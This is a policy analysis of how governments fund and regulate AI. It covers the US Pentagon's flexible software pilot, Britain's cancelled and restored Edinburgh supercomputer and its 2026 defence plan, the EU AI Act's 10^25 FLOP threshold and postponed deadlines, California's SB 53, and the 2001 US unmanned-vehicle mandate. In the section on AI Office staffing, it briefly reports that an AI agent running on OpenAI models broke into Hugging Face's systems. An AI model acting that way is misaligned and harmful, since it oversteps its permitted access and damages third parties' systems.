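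Congress has tried one version of flexible funding, for software. Since fiscal 2021 a pilot has let selected programmes pay for development, purchase and upkeep from a single budget line. It started with eight programmes, including the Pentagon team behind Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage. Managers liked no longer having to assign every update to a spending category. But when the Pentagon asked to add programmes for fiscal 2022, the appropriators refused because it had not given them quantitative evidence that the pilot worked better than normal funding.

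The pilot has done little to settle the question that matters to Congress, whether looser rules produce better software sooner. Evidence on this was always going to be hard to produce, because the eight programmes had little in common and nobody had set up a comparison group or recorded how long updates took before the pilot. The commission did not base its 2024 proposal on the pilot. It proposed that any of the three kinds of money should be able to pay for software at every stage, which would solve the manager's problem without a special budget line.

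Britain has chosen to reserve a share of its defence equipment budget for new technology. American appropriators accept something similar when they set the amount themselves. The House bill provides over $1.7 billion for two organisations that buy new technology from commercial firms and speed it into service, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The Senate bill includes $1.9 billion of flexible money for emerging needs in military readiness. Each sum is under 4 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted for DAWG, but is far more likely to become law.

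## Britain: AI computing money cancelled and restored, and a defence plan with a share for new technology

British ministers can announce a project long before anyone puts money for it in a budget, whereas American defence officials had to ask Congress for their drone money before they could count on it. In 2023 British ministers promised scientists a huge supercomputer and a larger national pool of AI chips. A new government shelved most of the plan in August 2024 and restored it the following June. The supercomputer should now open in early 2028, at least two years late.

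### The promise and the cancellation

In March 2023 the Conservative government announced £900 million for two projects (Coveney and Highfield, 2024, *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*). One was an exascale supercomputer, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second, for all kinds of science. The other was the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and start-ups access to AI chips. In October 2023 the government chose the University of Edinburgh to host the supercomputer, which was meant to go live in 2025, according to Data Center Dynamics. By then the machine's price was £800 million. The government also promised the AI Research Resource £300 million and later another £500 million.

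Labour won the July 2024 election. On 2 August the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology dropped the £800 million and the £500 million, a total of £1.3 billion. It kept the £300 million because that money was already in place, The Herald reported. By then the university had spent £31 million on a new wing for the machine.

The department's official reason was that its predecessors had never allocated the money. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told a House of Lords committee in November 2024 that he had cut nothing, because the programme "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). He said his options were to take the money from the rest of his budget, carry on as if it existed, or ask the Treasury for funds it did not have.

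This is a fair defence in accounting terms. Kyle said that nobody had been able to show him any departmental document confirming the funding. But the university had spent money because of a government announcement, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether an announcement is funded.

### Why an announcement is not an allocation

Every few years the Treasury holds a spending review, which sets each department's budget ceilings for several years ahead, one for day-to-day spending and another for capital, such as buildings and machines. The 2021 review set budgets up to the 2024–25 financial year, and in mid-2024 no department had a budget for any later year.

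Announcing a project between spending reviews does not raise a department's spending limit. The department can pay for the project only if the chancellor raises that limit, if it moves money from elsewhere in its budget, or if the Treasury pays from its reserve. Even with an allocation, the department normally needs the Treasury's explicit consent to spend above a set amount, according to the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework*.

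The reserve is a contingency fund that the Treasury holds for the whole government. HM Treasury's *Fixing the foundations* (2024), an audit that Rachel Reeves ordered on becoming chancellor, sets out the test for ordinary claims. The cost must be unforeseen, unavoidable and more than the department can afford. The supercomputer would have failed at least the first two conditions, since ministers had announced it and were free not to buy it. Most capability surprises would also fail the test unless they did damage, as with the EU's proposed crisis loans.

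The reserve was also almost used up. It held £9.2 billion for day-to-day spending in 2024–25, and claims that met the test, plus some technical adjustments, came to £8.6 billion. The previous government had also been counting on it to pay for £2.6 billion of policies announced since 2021 without funding, including cheap bus fares.

In all, departments faced £35.3 billion of extra costs. After subtracting the reserve and the underspending it expected, the Treasury put the gap at £21.9 billion. Part of the gap came from the new government's decision to accept pay awards, which added £9.4 billion. Some of the costs, notably pay, would be permanent, as the Institute for Fiscal Studies pointed out, so a reserve that covers one year's surprises could not solve the problem.

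Much of the trouble came from an ordinary inflation forecast. The 2021 review fixed budgets in cash when forecasters expected prices to rise by about 7 per cent over three years. By 2024 the Treasury expected a rise of 15 per cent, and the higher inflation had made budgets at least £15 billion smaller in real terms than planned.

The science department blamed the cancellation on "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments", according to Times Higher Education. But the £21.9 billion covers only day-to-day spending, and a supercomputer is mostly a capital cost. The Treasury expected departments to handle capital pressures within their existing budgets, so Kyle had to find the £1.3 billion in his department's budget.

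Reeves then changed the rules so that each spending review would cover at least three years, which meant departments would always have medium-term plans, and the independent Office for Budget Responsibility would assess every fiscally significant announcement. These changes make it harder to make unfunded promises, but they do not help a department find money quickly when AI develops unexpectedly.

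### What had changed by June 2025

Reeves restored the Edinburgh project in the spending review of June 2025, ten months after the cancellation. In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set out plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030.

| | Promised in 2023 | August 2024 | Plan of July 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh supercomputer | £800 million, opening in 2025 | Shelved | Up to £750 million, opening in 2027 | Under construction, opening in early 2028 |
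| AI Research Resource | £300 million, then £500 million more | £300 million kept, £500 million shelved | Over £1 billion more by 2030 | A further large machine promised for 2030 |

The budget had clearly changed. The 2025 review set new spending limits for several years, so the Treasury could spread the cost of a large machine over that period. Kyle, who was still science secretary, signed the roadmap, which fits his claim that he had objected only to the missing money.

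The government's view of AI seems to have changed as well. The AI Research Resource accounted for 38 per cent of the money shelved in 2024, but gets more than Edinburgh under the 2025 plan. If the budget alone had changed, the two projects would probably have come back in roughly their old proportions. The roadmap attributes the greater urgency to geopolitical, economic and technological developments since the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. At METR's estimated rate for models released since 2024, the length of task that AI can complete grew about tenfold between the two decisions. Most likely the new budget explains why the money came back, and the new view of AI explains how ministers divided it.

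The roadmap also forecasts that demand for computing power at the frontier of AI will rise 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. The AI Research Resource is planned to grow 20-fold, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" (a measure based on the less precise calculations that AI uses, so not comparable with Edinburgh's). If both figures prove right, the public resource will be 500 times smaller relative to the frontier than it was in 2025. It doesn't need to keep up with the largest companies, because it mainly serves researchers, start-ups and public bodies. But a forecast that large could justify almost any amount of spending, so it is little help to the Treasury in judging whether £1 billion is the right sum.

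The schedule deals with uncertainty better. Annual spending on the AI Research Resource rises gradually to over £300 million in 2029, so officials will make many purchases late, when they know more. They can rent cloud computing as well as buy machines, and the roadmap leaves the choice of chips open.

In June 2026 the UK government promised £750 million for an AI supercomputer that will join the resource in 2030. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* explains that this is separate from the £750 million for Edinburgh. The new sum includes a £150 million advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy chips that suppliers have yet to deliver, in this case chips that run finished AI models. This kind of commitment leaves much of the technical risk with the chip designers, since a buyer normally pays only for chips that meet the agreed terms.

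### What the reversal cost

The university's £31 million was probably not wasted, because the machine is going to the same site. The delay was the larger loss. According to *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, construction began in June 2026 and the building should be ready in autumn 2027. The centre's newsletter, EPCC (2026), reports that the purchase of the machine began at the end of July 2026. The centre expects to know the winning supplier in early 2027 and to start the service in the first quarter of 2028.

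The cancellation lasted ten months, less than half of the delay. After ministers restored the project, officials took another 13 months to open the competition. The machine was due in 2025 but had no budget in August 2024, so it would have been late whichever party was in government.

Britain will also have no national supercomputer for general science for more than a year, because UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, decided to close the current machine, ARCHER2, before its successor arrives. Mark Parsons, who directs the Edinburgh centre, calls the decision inexplicable. The 2025 roadmap had warned that most public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, and had promised multi-year funding to prevent such "cliff-edges". An independent report estimates that ARCHER2 has brought the economy more than £4.2 billion in benefits. Estimates like this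 tend to be generous, but a loss of even 1 per cent of that sum would exceed the cost of the university's new wing.

Waiting had some advantages. The new machine will rely on graphics processors, the kind of chip that AI also uses, and Parsons notes that scientists have used the extra years to adapt much of their software to them. The government will also get newer chips for slightly less than the original price. Computers bought later are usually better, so a delay does less harm here than in most public projects, such as building a bridge. These advantages are still little help to a climate scientist who needs the machine in 2027.

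### A defence plan with money for four years

The Ministry of Defence had also promised more than its budget could cover. Its last long-term equipment plan dated from 2023, and the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, had found a £16.9 billion gap between the equipment the ministry wanted and the funds available, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *The Defence Investment Plan*. The Strategic Defence Review set out a ten-year vision in 2025, and the ministry needed more than a year to turn it into a budget. One defence secretary could not support an early version of the plan. His successor, Dan Jarvis, published the UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) at the end of June 2026, weeks after taking the job.

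The defence plan provides £298 billion over four years, with annual funding rising from £68.3 billion in 2026–27 to £79.1 billion in 2029–30. The total is £15 billion more than the 2025 spending review allowed, though most of the increase is for day-to-day costs such as training and repairs. The plan is a policy paper that ministers can change without a vote, whereas France puts its multi-year defence budgets into law.

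Airforce Technology noted that ministers had previously spoken of clear funding for a decade. The ministry presents the shorter period partly as a deliberate choice. Unlike earlier plans, this one leaves some spending between 2030 and 2035 unallocated so that the forces can respond to new threats and technology. This is sensible, because no AI forecast is worth much for those years. But the Treasury will not set budgets for most of that period until the next spending review, and the plan already earmarks minimum sums for 2030 to 2035, including at least £130 billion for people and £32 billion for ships and other naval equipment. The plan does not state how much is left over, so nobody can yet judge how much freedom later planners will have.

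The ministry will also keep a contingency reserve, rising from 1.2 per cent of its budget (about £800 million) in 2026–27 to 2 per cent (about £1.6 billion) in 2029–30 and at least 5 per cent by 2035. The reserve will reach the customary 2 to 3 per cent only at the end of the four years. The ministry intends it for inflation and overruns, and overruns may well use it all, since 47 of the 49 major defence projects were late or over budget when Labour took office.

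Another rule almost directly addresses the Edinburgh problem. The ministry will start work on a new capability only once its top official is satisfied that it is affordable and deliverable within the whole budget. Until then, the project waits on a prioritised list. Contractors should therefore receive fewer unfunded promises. But a new technology has to wait for room in the budget or displace something else, which could delay the response if AI suddenly made a different kind of weapon urgent.

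Replacing an existing project also costs money. The plan includes a £500 million fund for changes that save money later, and officials can use it to pay the penalties for ending a contract early. Multi-year budgets rarely set aside money for changing course, which is one reason old projects continue.

### A tenth of the equipment budget

The plan protects new technology in two ways. First, it ring-fences £400 million a year, or £1.6 billion by 2030, for UK Defence Innovation, an agency set up in July 2025 to get new technology to the forces quickly. The government cannot spend this money on other projects, such as a late warship. But the amount stays the same while the defence budget grows by 16 per cent, so the agency's share of the budget falls from 0.59 to 0.51 per cent.

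The ministry also promises to spend at least 10 per cent of its annual equipment budget on "novel technologies". The planned amounts, in millions of pounds, are below. The total also includes cyber defence, space, and weapons such as lasers.

| | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy | 380 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Uncrewed systems | 330 | 340 | 220 | 160 |
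| Other | 910 | 890 | 980 | 1,100 |
| All novel technology | 2,100 | 2,600 | 3,100 | 3,200 |
| Share of equipment spending | 12% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

Like the portfolio budgets that American reformers propose, a fixed share does not commit the ministry to a particular technology. Planners could move funds from uncrewed aircraft to software in 2028 and still meet the target.

The same vagueness weakens the protection, because a ministry short of money could meet the target by relabelling equipment it already planned to buy. The "Other" category takes about 35 per cent of the money over four years and 43 per cent in the first year, and almost anything new might fit under it. The boundary between "AI and autonomy" and "uncrewed systems" is also unclear, since many drones fit both.

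The target is also too low to force any change, because planned spending already exceeds it in the first year. By 2029–30 the ministry could cut about £1.2 billion from new technology, nearly as much as it plans to spend on AI and autonomy, and still reach 10 per cent. The target would prevent only a very deep cut, so most of the planned growth depends on ministers keeping to the plan.

The plan lists four specific AI investments, worth £300 million over four years or about 0.1 per cent of the total budget, although the ministry expects to spend much more on AI inside other programmes. One of the four, a £100 million taskforce called RAID, works in sprints of six to nine months and uses the results to decide what to expand. This resembles staged funding and suits the pace of AI much better than the plan's four-year budget does.

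### Three months to a contract

In April 2026 the ministry replaced its single purchasing process with separate ones for different types of purchase. Software, AI and off-the-shelf products now go through a process meant to produce a contract within three months. Previously, contracts worth more than £20 million took 6.5 years on average, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026).

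The three months are a target, and the old average covers large contracts of every kind, including weapons that take years to specify, so these figures do not show that buying has become 26 times faster. Many software purchases were presumably quicker than the average. The ministry reports that buyers have opted to use at least one of its six faster contracting routes for over 300 purchases, but that count does not measure how long they waited. The target still matters, because METR's latest trend implies more than 21 doublings in 6.5 years, and a specification written at the start of the old process could be useless by the end.

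CSIS is more concerned with what happens after delivery. An AI model that passed its tests may fail six months later because the data it receives has changed or opponents have learned to fool it. The ministry's AI directive requires staff to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and to check a model again whenever someone modifies it. CSIS finds that contracts do not yet turn these duties into specific terms. The standard clauses deal with patents, designs and technical documents, and were not written with training data or a model's internal settings in mind. The ministry could therefore own a failing system without the right to the materials needed to repair or replace it.

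The think tank proposes that contracts include ring-fenced money for monitoring and retraining, and that they list the events that would prompt a decision to retrain. Its examples are signs of drift, incident reports from operators, changes in the battlefield and changes in defence policy. A named official would have to make each decision. The ministry would also define which changes are routine, so that small updates don't each need a full approval.

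These are trigger clauses, and they look more workable than clauses tied to AI progress in general because officials can test one model on one task and compare the result with its score at delivery. They would need a place to run the tests, and the ministry's testing facility, the AI Model Arena, is still a pilot without permanent funding. They would also need skilled buyers, but a parliamentary inquiry in 2025 found that AI expertise had little influence on purchasing decisions.

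CSIS's list leaves out the arrival of a much better model, which matters a great deal for fast-moving technology. A system might work exactly as it did when delivered and still be far behind what an opponent can buy. The think tank partly covers this with another proposal, which would require suppliers to provide the tools for moving to a competitor's system. A buyer who can switch cheaply doesn't need to predict which model will be best in 2029. But the ministry would still need money for the replacement, and the rule that new projects must first fit the budget could delay the purchase.

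### What the suppliers doubt

In the summer of 2026, many suppliers were unconvinced by the reforms. Coulter (2026) interviewed founders and investors for *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* in June, two months after the fast lane opened. Craig Beddis, who runs the defence simulation company Hadean, complained that the ministry could not connect funding with users who had a real need, and that start-ups could not survive on free trials. Andy Bloxham, an investor at Foresight Group, called RAID a credible attempt to work at the speed of software, but said it sat on top of a system "never designed for that pace".

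They would benefit from faster and larger contracts. But Beddis's complaint is about the stage before fast-track contracting begins. A three-month contracting process is little help to a company that has spent a year looking for an official with both a problem to solve and a budget.

The investment plan removed some of the uncertainty two weeks later. Hill (2026), in *Industry relief over UK DIP tempered by lack of detail*, found industry leaders relieved but still worried about how the ministry would carry out the plan. By late July another new defence secretary, Wes Streeting, was crediting the plan with £11.8 billion of contracts in ten days, about 4 per cent of the four-year budget (Jones 2026, *£11.8bn in 10 days*). Contracts worth that much can't be negotiated in ten days, so most of them must have been waiting for the plan, and the months of delay had probably held them up.

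The ministry has to report to Parliament every year on progress and on changes to its spending, starting by July 2027. The plan does not require the ministry to publish how long contracts in the fast lane took, or how many of the AI systems it bought still work as they did on delivery.

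## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold, review clauses and postponed deadlines

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a company that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion calculations, to train an AI model must normally meet extra safety duties. The threshold relies on a forecast that this much computing power will continue to distinguish the most capable models.

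### How the threshold got into the law

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants, for example. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. They added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

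The EU's seven-year budget was already law by then, but the AI Act was luckily still a draft, so its negotiators could add a chapter. If the Act had been adopted earlier, it would have had no rules for the AI systems that most people now use.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documents and publish a summary of the model's training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also deal with dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026).

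The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing. Training at that scale then cost tens of millions of euros. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly twice the threshold.

### How officials can adjust it

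A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. The maker of a video generator, for instance, might argue that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

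The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 allows this request only for designated models, so the provider of a model that crossed the threshold in 2023 and is now obsolete cannot make one.

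Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It would do so by delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers the law gives it. Article 97 gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. On the trend in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.6-fold each year. At that rate it would grow between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold during the objection period, which is tolerable. The weakness is that Article 51 sets no date by which the Commission must review the threshold.

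*Article 112* requires the European Commission to check the Act's bans and its list of high-risk uses once a year. This yearly check does not cover the compute threshold. A wider report is due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. If Epoch's trend held, the largest training run would grow about 450-fold between the Act's entry into force and that deadline.

By late 2026 the EU had used only some of these tools. The clearest result was a July 2026 ban on AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. Apps that turn photographs of people into nude images had spread since 2024. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the duty to keep the bans under review. The Commission can only recommend a new ban, which Parliament and the Council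 must then pass.

The threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's online copy of the law, *Article 51*. The Commission's research centre has at least begun the groundwork, publishing six reports on how the Act should treat general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*.

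When the Commission described its enforcement tools in July 2026, it did not report that any provider had rebutted the presumption or that it had designated any model on other criteria. The scientific panel could have done little to help, since it had only just held its first meeting, two years after the Act entered into force. The Act also requires a public list of models with systemic risk. The July announcement linked to guidelines and codes of practice but not to a list, so outsiders have to estimate how many such models there are.

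### Models above the line

Epoch has identified 33 publicly known models at or above the threshold, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025, so the true number must now be higher.

| Threshold | Date | Models above it | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain | Epoch's count |
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
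| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (range 10 to 80) | Epoch's projection, May 2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2030 | About 235 (range 61 to 528) | Epoch's projection, May 2025 |

The forecast for 2028 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Epoch's projections cover only models that it considers notable and count a model and its later variants once, so a law that treated each variant separately would cover more models.

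These numbers are uncertain. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch often infers it from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Commission can get better information, because providers must notify it and it can demand their records.

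### Compute as a trigger

Training compute has advantages as a trigger. Engineers can calculate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, and a company usually knows the approximate figure before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. More compute also tends to produce better benchmark scores. A trigger based on ability would require officials to agree on tests, keep the questions secret and replace the tests every year or so as models mastered them.

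But the link between compute and ability keeps changing, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth too little to meet the threshold, but Epoch's estimate based on its benchmark scores was 1.5 × 10^25, 50% above the threshold. This one mismatch could be an ordinary estimation error, but it is the kind to expect when efficiency improves.

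Distillation makes this easier. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up some of the large one's ability. Recital 111 of the Act counts the computing power used to generate such training data, but it does not mention the power used to train the large model. A small model could therefore remain below 10^25 even though its abilities depend on a training run far above it.

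The threshold also doesn't count the computation a model does when it answers. A reasoning model improves its answer by working through many steps after the user asks a question, so a provider can make a model more capable without adding to the training total. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's o3-mini is probably below the threshold because it is small, and GPT-4 is above it. Yet o3-mini solves much harder mathematics problems. Epoch doesn't try to infer the training compute of reasoning models from their benchmark scores, because the usual relationship between the two doesn't hold when a model does extra computation to answer.

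The threshold also covers models that few people would now consider dangerous. Epoch's list includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model that its developer reported training with almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3, from February 2025, took an estimated 46 times as much compute, but the same presumption applies to both.

The Commission can correct the threshold's errors by designating small models as posing systemic risk and by exempting large ones when it accepts their makers' arguments that they are harmless. A crude threshold is therefore defensible as a first filter, as long as the Commission has time to make these corrections.

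### Whether to raise the threshold

Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold, but the two would move it in opposite directions. If developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, officials should lower the threshold to keep covering models at that level. If chips become cheaper, more companies can afford to cross the threshold, and officials would have to raise it to keep the number of covered models manageable.

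The Act's definition of systemic risk favours raising the compute threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption is meant to identify models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. On that reading, a model should leave the category as better ones overtake it, and the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve. Epoch concludes, on more practical grounds, that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

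The best objection is that a model does not become safer because a better one exists. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, it can still do so when 200 others can too, and there are more companies that might neglect their safeguards. This is right about the danger, but it supports a rule based on what a model can do, which FLOP measure poorly. A sensible compromise would be to raise the threshold for the automatic presumption and designate the smaller models that fail particular safety tests. The EU could do this without a new law, but it would need many more testers.

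### California's yearly report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, also uses a compute threshold but has a different way of updating it. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

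| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Exceptions | Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models | None |
| Who can change the threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature |
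| When officials must review it | When necessary, with no fixed date | Every year, starting by 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that they are covered. These conditions favour keeping compute as the measure, even if the threshold changes.

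The first report, due in less than four weeks, will probably have to address a threshold that no longer covers only a few models, since Epoch expected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by then. The revenue test limits the problem, because a small company with one large model has lighter duties, and the number of companies that earn over $500 million a year will grow more slowly than the number of models.

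California's officials must review the definition every year but cannot change it, and the legislature is free to ignore them. The Commission can change the EU's threshold in a few months but has no deadline for doing so. A better clause would require the body that can change the threshold to publish an assessment every year. This would create some uncertainty for developers, who would have to plan training runs without knowing the next year's threshold.

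### The deadlines that moved

The EU's largest change to the Act postponed risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties for high-risk systems. This change was unrelated to advances in AI. The duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, had been due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

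Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that translate the law's general requirements into engineering steps. A company that follows a recognised standard can presume that it complies. The standards were late, and many governments were slow to set up enforcement authorities. By March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, although the deadline was August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

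The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. Through its consultations, it had found problems that could jeopardise the start of key provisions, according to the proposal circulated by the Council of the European Union. Parliament and the Council agreed, and the new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

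| | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available. They would have applied six months after that confirmation for the listed uses and twelve months after it for products, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Parliament and the Council dropped this condition and made those two dates the start dates.

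The trigger would have let the duties start earlier if the standards arrived early, but companies would have had to prepare without a date, and the Commission would have decided when its own preparations were good enough. The fixed dates give companies certainty, but they will arrive whether or not the standards exist. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but if the standards are late again, the EU's only remedy will be another amendment.

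The case for delay was strong on the narrow question of readiness. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the aim as giving companies access to standards and guidelines before the requirements start. Without them, each company would have had to guess what an adequate risk assessment looked like, possibly in a country with no working regulator to ask. Large firms could have paid lawyers for advice, but small ones would have struggled. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time, although they still had to start telling customers about chatbots in August.

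The delay leaves people who apply for jobs or loans less protected than planned. Although the Omnibus is meant not to reduce protection, someone whom a faulty recruitment system rejects in 2027 will lack the safeguards that the 2024 law had scheduled for that year. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but they do not require the same checks in advance.

The delay also enlarges a permanent exemption. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that a company that has sold one unit of a system before that date can keep selling the same model afterwards. Developers now have 16 more months to launch recruitment or credit-scoring systems under the exemption. Companies update AI products often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But a company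 could also avoid improving a system to keep it exempt, which is a bad incentive for a safety law to create. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Postponement also rewards those who are late. Companies that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained nothing over those that waited, and governments that missed their deadlines faced no penalty. The EU should expect companies and governments to prepare more slowly for the next deadline unless the Commission can show that it will not be postponed again.

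In 2024 legislators wrongly assumed that standards bodies and 27 governments could finish their administrative preparations within two years. The rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act most exposed to surprises in AI, still started on time in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as planned.

### New duties, few staff

On 24 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office can now order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

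The office has few people to do this. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wanted another 38 for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, those posts should become available during 2027, after the first months of enforcement.

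Even with the new posts, the two units would have about 110 people, or one employee for every one to three models if the number of models above the threshold reached 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. They must also handle complaints, check AI systems and answer national authorities. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, wants the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems the only realistic plan, and it amounts to an informal threshold well above 10^25.

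The Omnibus added to the AI Office's workload by making it the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The law requires the Commission to give the office adequate staff and money, but "without prejudice to" the next seven-year budget and the annual budget procedure, so the office has binding duties but its resources depend on separate negotiations.

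The Omnibus provides some income. Companies pay for pre-market tests of their high-risk systems, and the office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. Fines go into the general EU budget, so a large one would not by itself pay for more inspectors.

An incident in July 2026 showed why staffing matters. Days before the Commission's powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The compute threshold was not an obstacle, since OpenAI's leading models far exceed any plausible one. The office needed people who could quickly find out what had happened and whether the company had met its duties.

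Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. The EU's next budget framework starts seven months earlier, and governments are still arguing over whether to freeze the EU's staff numbers for its duration. If the evaluation finds that the office needs twice as many people, the Commission will have to find the posts within ceilings that governments set before it was finished.

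## The 2001 US mandate for unmanned vehicles

In October 2000, the US Congress set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack far inside enemy territory, would be unmanned by 2010, along with "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015. Both goals were in Section 220 of *Public Law 106-398*, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001. The forecast behind them was much bolder than the one behind the AI Act's compute threshold, but nobody had a power like the European Commission's to change that threshold within months. The armed forces missed both goals by a wide margin.

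### Where the numbers came from

John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed the goals. Inside Defense reported that his first version gave the military ten years to replace a third of its tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles. He later narrowed the aircraft goal to deep strike and allowed five more years for ground vehicles. Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000) describes his reasons. The United States had just fought in Kosovo without losing anyone in combat, and Warner believed the public would never again accept the losses of earlier wars. He also hoped that advanced machines would attract recruits. Both are good reasons to want unmanned vehicles, but neither affects how soon engineers could build them.

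Warner relied on industry to judge whether the plan was technically feasible. He told the Senate in July 2000 that Kent Kresa, chief executive of the arms maker Northrop Grumman, had assured him it was. The Congressional Record's *Unmanned Combat Vehicle Initiative* (2000) reprints an article in which Kresa made the case. Kresa wrote that cruise missiles accounted for 72 per cent of strikes in a four-day campaign against Iraq in 1998, compared with 6 per cent in the first four days of the 1991 Gulf War. Nearly all his other evidence also concerned aircraft. He offered no test results for driverless ground vehicles, and his company stood to sell the aircraft he was recommending.

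In tests, the Army's experimental vehicles had reached about 16 km/h, against an eventual target of 64 km/h, according to StrategyPage's *Armor* (2000). Their sensors could see about 70 metres ahead, which a vehicle at the target speed would cover in about four seconds. Paul Hoeper, the Army's chief weapons buyer, still thought that developing the vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem. Philip Condit, who ran Boeing, expected money to be a harder problem than technology.

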